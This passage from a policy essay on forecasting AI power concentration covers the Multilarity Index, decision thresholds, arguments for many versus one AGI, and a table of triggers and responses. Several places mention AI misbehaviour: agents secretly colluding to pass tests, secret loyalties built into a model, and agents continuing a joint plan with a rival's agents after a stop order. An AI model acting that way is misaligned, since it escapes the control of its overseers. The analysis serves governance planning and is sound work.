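Another way to combine signals is to average them into an index. *The Multilarity* (Reilly, 2026) contains the most direct attempt to do this for convergence. Reilly uses "multilarity" to mean a world in which intelligence grows at a superhuman rate but remains spread across many independent holders.

Reilly counts two AI deployments as one if they share their weights, training data, operator and control system, whatever their brand names. To count as two, they must differ in most of seven respects, including who controls them, who holds their security keys and which country they operate in. The Capability Concentration Ratio is the largest holder's share of capability. It is 1 if one holder has all of it and 1/n if n holders have equal shares. Because there is no agreed way to measure capability, Reilly requires at least two separate measures, such as test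 scores and share of usage.

The Multilarity Index combines four components into a score from 0, for a singleton, to 1:

MI = w₁(1 − CCR) + w₂ × lineage diversity + w₃ × divergence half-life + w₄ × absorption resistance

Here CCR is the Capability Concentration Ratio, and the w's are weights that the index's publisher must disclose. Lineage diversity is the effective number of separate model lineages. The divergence half-life is the time it takes two different systems to become half as different. Absorption resistance is the fraction of participants that can leave any arrangement and that others can't take over, which testers should measure by trying to absorb them. Lineage diversity and the divergence half-life need rescaling to fit between 0 and 1.

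Reilly's sample record has a CCR of 0.41, an absorption resistance of 0.63 and an index of 0.58. With the stated weights, CCR and absorption resistance contribute 0.177 and 0.126 to the index. The other 0.277 must come from lineage diversity and the half-life, but a reader can't check this because Reilly doesn't define the rescaling. The record also gives only one measure of capability, although the rules require two.

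Even a correctly calculated index can hide what matters most. These two imaginary worlds have the same score:

| Component (after any rescaling) | Weight | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − CCR | 0.3 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Lineage diversity | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Divergence half-life | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Absorption resistance | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Index | | 0.58 | 0.58 |

In world A, the largest holder has 20% of capability, but hardly anyone could resist a takeover. In world B, one holder has 60%, but nine in ten participants could carry on without it. An index that weights its components equally would give B 0.61 and A 0.54, so whoever chooses the weights decides which world looks more plural. Reilly recognises much of this and writes that an index published without its components should count as unevidenced. Reilly also admits that the framework wouldn't detect participants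 that pass every test separately while secretly acting together.

*The Multilarity* is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. Reilly wrote it as an individual, no working group has endorsed it, and it is not an adopted standard. It expires on January 31, 2027.

*The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a broader measure of how power is shifting among AI companies, governments, civil society and others. It makes a reasonable case for an index, since a single figure can attract public attention and help governments see where to look. However, the index is still a conceptual framework without scores, and the paper acknowledges that reducing power to one number is a common pitfall. Its idea of recording what one party would lose by refusing another's demand would be useful even without an index.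 A forecaster could record this for a developer and its main supplier.

An index works best as a label on a table of its components. It shouldn't enter the Bayesian calculation alongside them, because that would count the same evidence twice.

### When a new probability should change a plan

A rise in the probability of convergence from 44% to 54% may matter a lot or not at all, depending on the decision. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss L if convergence happened. Ignoring other benefits, the precaution is worth taking if the probability of convergence is above C ÷ L.

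A government might spend $1 billion on a second AI supplier to avoid a $10 billion loss. It should do this if the probability of the loss is above 10%, so whether the forecaster counted revenue twice doesn't affect the decision. If the precaution cost $5 billion, the threshold would be 50%, and the decision would depend on whether revenue had been counted twice. When a decision is that sensitive, looking for a cheaper or more reversible precaution is usually better than arguing about a few percentage points.

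Lead time can matter more than probability. In *Designing a monitoring system to detect signals*, Haasnoot, van ’t Klooster and van Alphen (2018) address this for the Delta Programme, which prepares the Netherlands for floods and droughts. They start from when the existing defences would become inadequate, then subtract the time needed to study, prepare and build the next ones. This gives the latest date for a decision, and a useful signal has to arrive before then.

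The same reasoning works for AI. Suppose a government wants its own computing centre to be running before any developer has 50% of the world's AI computing power, and the centre takes two years to build. If the leader's share grows by a third each year, the government must start when that share is:

50% ÷ (4/3)² ≈ 28%

If it also wants six months of data above the threshold before spending the money, the threshold has to be lower:

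50% ÷ (4/3)^2.5 ≈ 24%

A government that waited for 50% would be more than two years late.

Haasnoot and colleagues judge a signal by whether people can measure it, whether it comes in time, how often it gives false alarms or misses real changes, whether it convinces decision-makers, and whether it is tied to an institution that can act. These criteria can conflict. Global sea level gives an earlier warning than sea level on the Dutch coast because the data are less noisy, but flood damage is more convincing to the people who must pay for dikes. For AI, shares of computing power are an early signal, while a supplier's refusal to serve a government department would be a late but very convincing one.

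A signal may also justify only more research. When the Delta Programme saw signs that the sea might rise faster than it had assumed, it investigated the consequences but didn't speed up construction. The same response may be right for many changes of ten percentage points.

Reversibility matters because the forecast may be wrong. A government can cancel a contract with a second supplier, but it would find it very hard to recreate five independent laboratories after merging them. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (2025) recommends designing policies from the start so that they can be revised and undone, because early interventions can lock in a path that is hard to correct later.

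### The case for many agents and the case for one

Two people with the same forecast may want opposite policies. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, whose Lag-Attack-Defense model describes when a leader could disable its rivals, tentatively prefer many agents to one. They imagine that each artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks, has a 10% chance of sharing humanity's values. A single winner would then have only a 10% chance of being safe. In a large population, about a tenth of the AIs would share our values, and people might survive by forming coalitions with them, as small states do.

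Concentrated power is the other main worry. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, points out that rivals have the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing. Without rivals, it would be easier to give an AI a secret loyalty to one person or group. A single project would also have less reason to sell its best systems to anyone else. Its designers could add checks and balances, but these would be easier to abandon than competition.

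One argument for a single agent is that each attempt to build a very powerful AI is dangerous. If every developer that builds one runs an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, ten developers create a risk of about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). Rivals may also cut corners on safety to finish first. *AI centralization and the One Ring*, which is mostly a warning about concentrated power, concedes that decentralised development may make it harder to maintain high safety standards. Many powerful AIs could also fight a long war with human casualties. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that if persistent conflict is likely enough, taking the risk once with a single AI could be safer, and that readers who prefer one agent can reverse their advice.

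Both calculations assume that developers' failures are independent. If all the AIs share the same flaw, having twenty instead of one doesn't make it more likely that at least one is trustworthy, and the twentieth attempt adds much less risk than the first. Evidence that models make the same mistakes therefore weakens both arguments.

The kind of single agent also matters. Forethought's 2024 paper concludes, with low confidence, that merging Western projects would probably be harmful, partly because China might respond by speeding up. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively calls an international project the most desirable feasible option, but raises concerns about bureaucracy and concentrated power. These positions are compatible because a project controlled by several governments is harder for any one of them to misuse.

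Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers what would make such a project safer if it turned into a world government. It favours a coalition of democracies, under an agreement that expires and must be renegotiated. Each country's voting power would be fixed, since a country might otherwise outvote the others by creating digital citizens. Countries outside the project would share the benefits and get credible assurances about their sovereignty, which would give them less reason to attack it.

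So if one developer's lead began to grow, a supporter of many agents might try to shrink it, while a supporter of one might try to put it under joint control. Forethought suggests three measures that a supporter of many agents could use: outside oversight, cheap access to the leader's near-best models, and a requirement that the leader sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its best model.

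### Actions and triggers

Some actions make sense whatever the forecast, so they don't have to wait for a signal. Forethought recommends protecting model weights from theft and developing reliable ways to detect secret loyalties, which would be dangerous whether one AI dominates or many coexist. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein recommend automatically finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, which would help AIs defend against each other and people defend against AI. A company or government can also practise working without its main AI supplier.

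For everything else, people can agree on a response before they agree on a forecast. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes this as one advantage of such commitments. For example, a commitment might require a developer to have strong safeguards in place if its model can guide a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. People who expect this soon and people who doubt it will ever happen can both sign. Karnofsky's examples concern dangerous capabilities, but the form also suits concentration of power.

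The thresholds below are illustrative and assume a preference for several agents. A government that preferred one agent would use the same signals but change some of the actions.

| Who acts | Signal | Threshold | Required duration | Second signal | Action | When to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Largest developer's share of the world's running AI computing power | Above 24% | Two quarters | Its best model is over six months ahead of every rival's | Build computing capacity that the leader can't withdraw | Share below 18% for four quarters; rent the capacity out |
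| Government | Second-placed developer's lag | Over nine months | Four quarters | The leader uses new models internally for longer before release | Require outside oversight and cheap access to near-best models | Lag under three months for four quarters |
| Funder | Average lag of open-weight models over the past year | Over nine months | Two half-yearly readings | Fewer than three developers have an open model within a year of the best | Pay to test, secure and host existing open models | Average under six months for two readings |
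| Funder | Correlation between leading models' errors on a fixed private test | Above 0.7 | Two yearly tests | All the models fail together twice as often as pairs of models would suggest | Move money from AI reviewers to human ones | Correlation below 0.5 in two yearly tests |
| Developer | Share of its computing power that competitors could withdraw within six months | Above 30% | Two quarters | In a drill, it can't move urgent work within the notice period | Sign a contract with a supplier that has no frontier laboratory | Share below 15% for a year and a successful drill; let spare contracts lapse |
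| Developer | Its agents continue a joint plan with a rival's agents after an order to stop | One case | None | The rival's records match | Disconnect its agents from outside agents at once, then investigate | Agents obey every stop order in 90 days of tests; reconnect in stages |

The second signal should come from different data than the first. In the top row, a rise in the leader's revenue would be weak confirmation of a rise in its computing power. A large lag would be better, although computing power affects the lag too. The government would also need quarterly figures from cloud companies, because public estimates of each developer's share come out less often.

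If open-weight models fall further behind, the funder supports existing models rather than founding another frontier developer. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein warn that more developers could make a single winner less likely but also make it harder for humanity to agree not to build dangerous AI, or to detect it and shut it down.

The last row requires no waiting because delay could do great harm and disconnection is easy to undo. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes a similar mixture, modelled on the bank rules that followed the 2008 financial crisis. Averages over recent weeks or quarters would set the normal level of safeguards, while one sufficiently alarming test result could tighten them immediately.

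Mehta also borrows the idea of "guided discretion" from banking regulation. Regulators look at how fast credit is growing relative to the economy and have to explain their decision in public, but the figure doesn't determine what they decide. A government could use the table the same way. If an indicator crossed a threshold and the government did nothing, it would have to say why.

A quarterly trigger would not help if a leader could disable its rivals within days of gaining the ability, so defences against that have to exist beforehand.

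### How triggers fail

A single release can trigger an intervention unnecessarily. A rule that responded to any four-month lead would have started one when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, but OpenAI roughly matched that model about a week later. Suppose random variation pushes a signal over its threshold in 20% of quarters. Requiring two quarters in a row reduces false alarms to 4% if the errors are independent, or somewhat more if the same measurement error persists. This requirement also delays the response to a real change by three months.

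Moving a threshold after the data arrive is harder to prevent, because there are often good reasons to do it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), requested by the state's governor, calls thresholds imperfect but often necessary, and recommends ways to update their values or replace the measure. But a developer can also drop a commitment when it becomes inconvenient. Mehta notes that a February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's safety policy replaced earlier commitments to pause with roadmaps and risk reports. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a change like this reflects better knowledge or commercial pressure.

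*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* proposes that developers should act as if they had made commitments several years ago. It argues that a list written in 2020 would have called for a pause if AI appeared deceptive, which has since happened. This is a useful check on whether people have become used to things that once alarmed them. But someone who writes the 2020 list today already knows what happened, so its thresholds are also chosen after seeing the data. A better safeguard is to apply a change only to data that nobody has seen yet.

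Developers also have reasons to game whatever governments measure. Suppose a leader has 60% of a market and two rivals have 20% each, so the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) is 4,400. If the leader splits into three nominally separate companies of equal size, the HHI falls to 2,000, although the same people control 60% of the market. Reilly calls this "plurality theater" and recommends trusting practical tests more than documents. For instance, an inspector could ask one of the three companies to operate for a week without the other two.

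Another defence comes from banking. Banks can use their own models to estimate how risky their assets are, and some chose assumptions that made the risk look small. Under newer rules, the figure a bank uses can't be lower than 72.5% of the standard one. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $50 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. Mehta suggests that AI developers should likewise publish both their own figure and a standard one, so that outsiders can audit the difference. Mehta concedes that AI capability has no equivalent of a balance sheet to audit, and that precise-looking figures could give false assurance.

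The hardest problem is that policies change the trends they respond to. Suppose the leader's share of computing power falls after a government buys chips for its rivals. Without the purchase, such a fall might have had a 20% chance under convergence and a 50% chance under stable multipolarity, for a likelihood ratio of 0.4. With the purchase, the chances might be 60% and 75%, for a ratio of 0.8. Starting from even odds, the probability of convergence should then drop to 44%, not 29%. These numbers are illustrative too, but a forecaster who forgets the purchase will underestimate the probability of convergence and make the policy look more effective than it was.

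A successful policy can then look unnecessary. If the government withdraws its support as soon as the share falls below 24%, the share may rise again, and the policy will switch on and off. The table sets lower thresholds for reversal partly for this reason. Withdrawing support in stages would also let the government see whether the rivals could manage without it.

A warning of convergence can help bring it about. A government that expects one developer to win might merge its laboratories so that the winner is its own, and other governments might do the same. Safety rules can have a similar effect. If only the largest developers can afford to comply, smaller ones would leave, the HHI would rise, and officials might respond with more rules. Mehta would exempt smaller developers from most requirements for this reason. Developers may also race to pass a milestone before stricter rules apply,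 or hide that they have passed it.

Forecasters can reduce the error that policy changes introduce by recording the date of every major policy next to the data, along with a forecast of what would have happened without it. They can also compare the trend with those in similar markets in countries that adopted no such policy, but few countries would be unaffected because AI developers sell worldwide.
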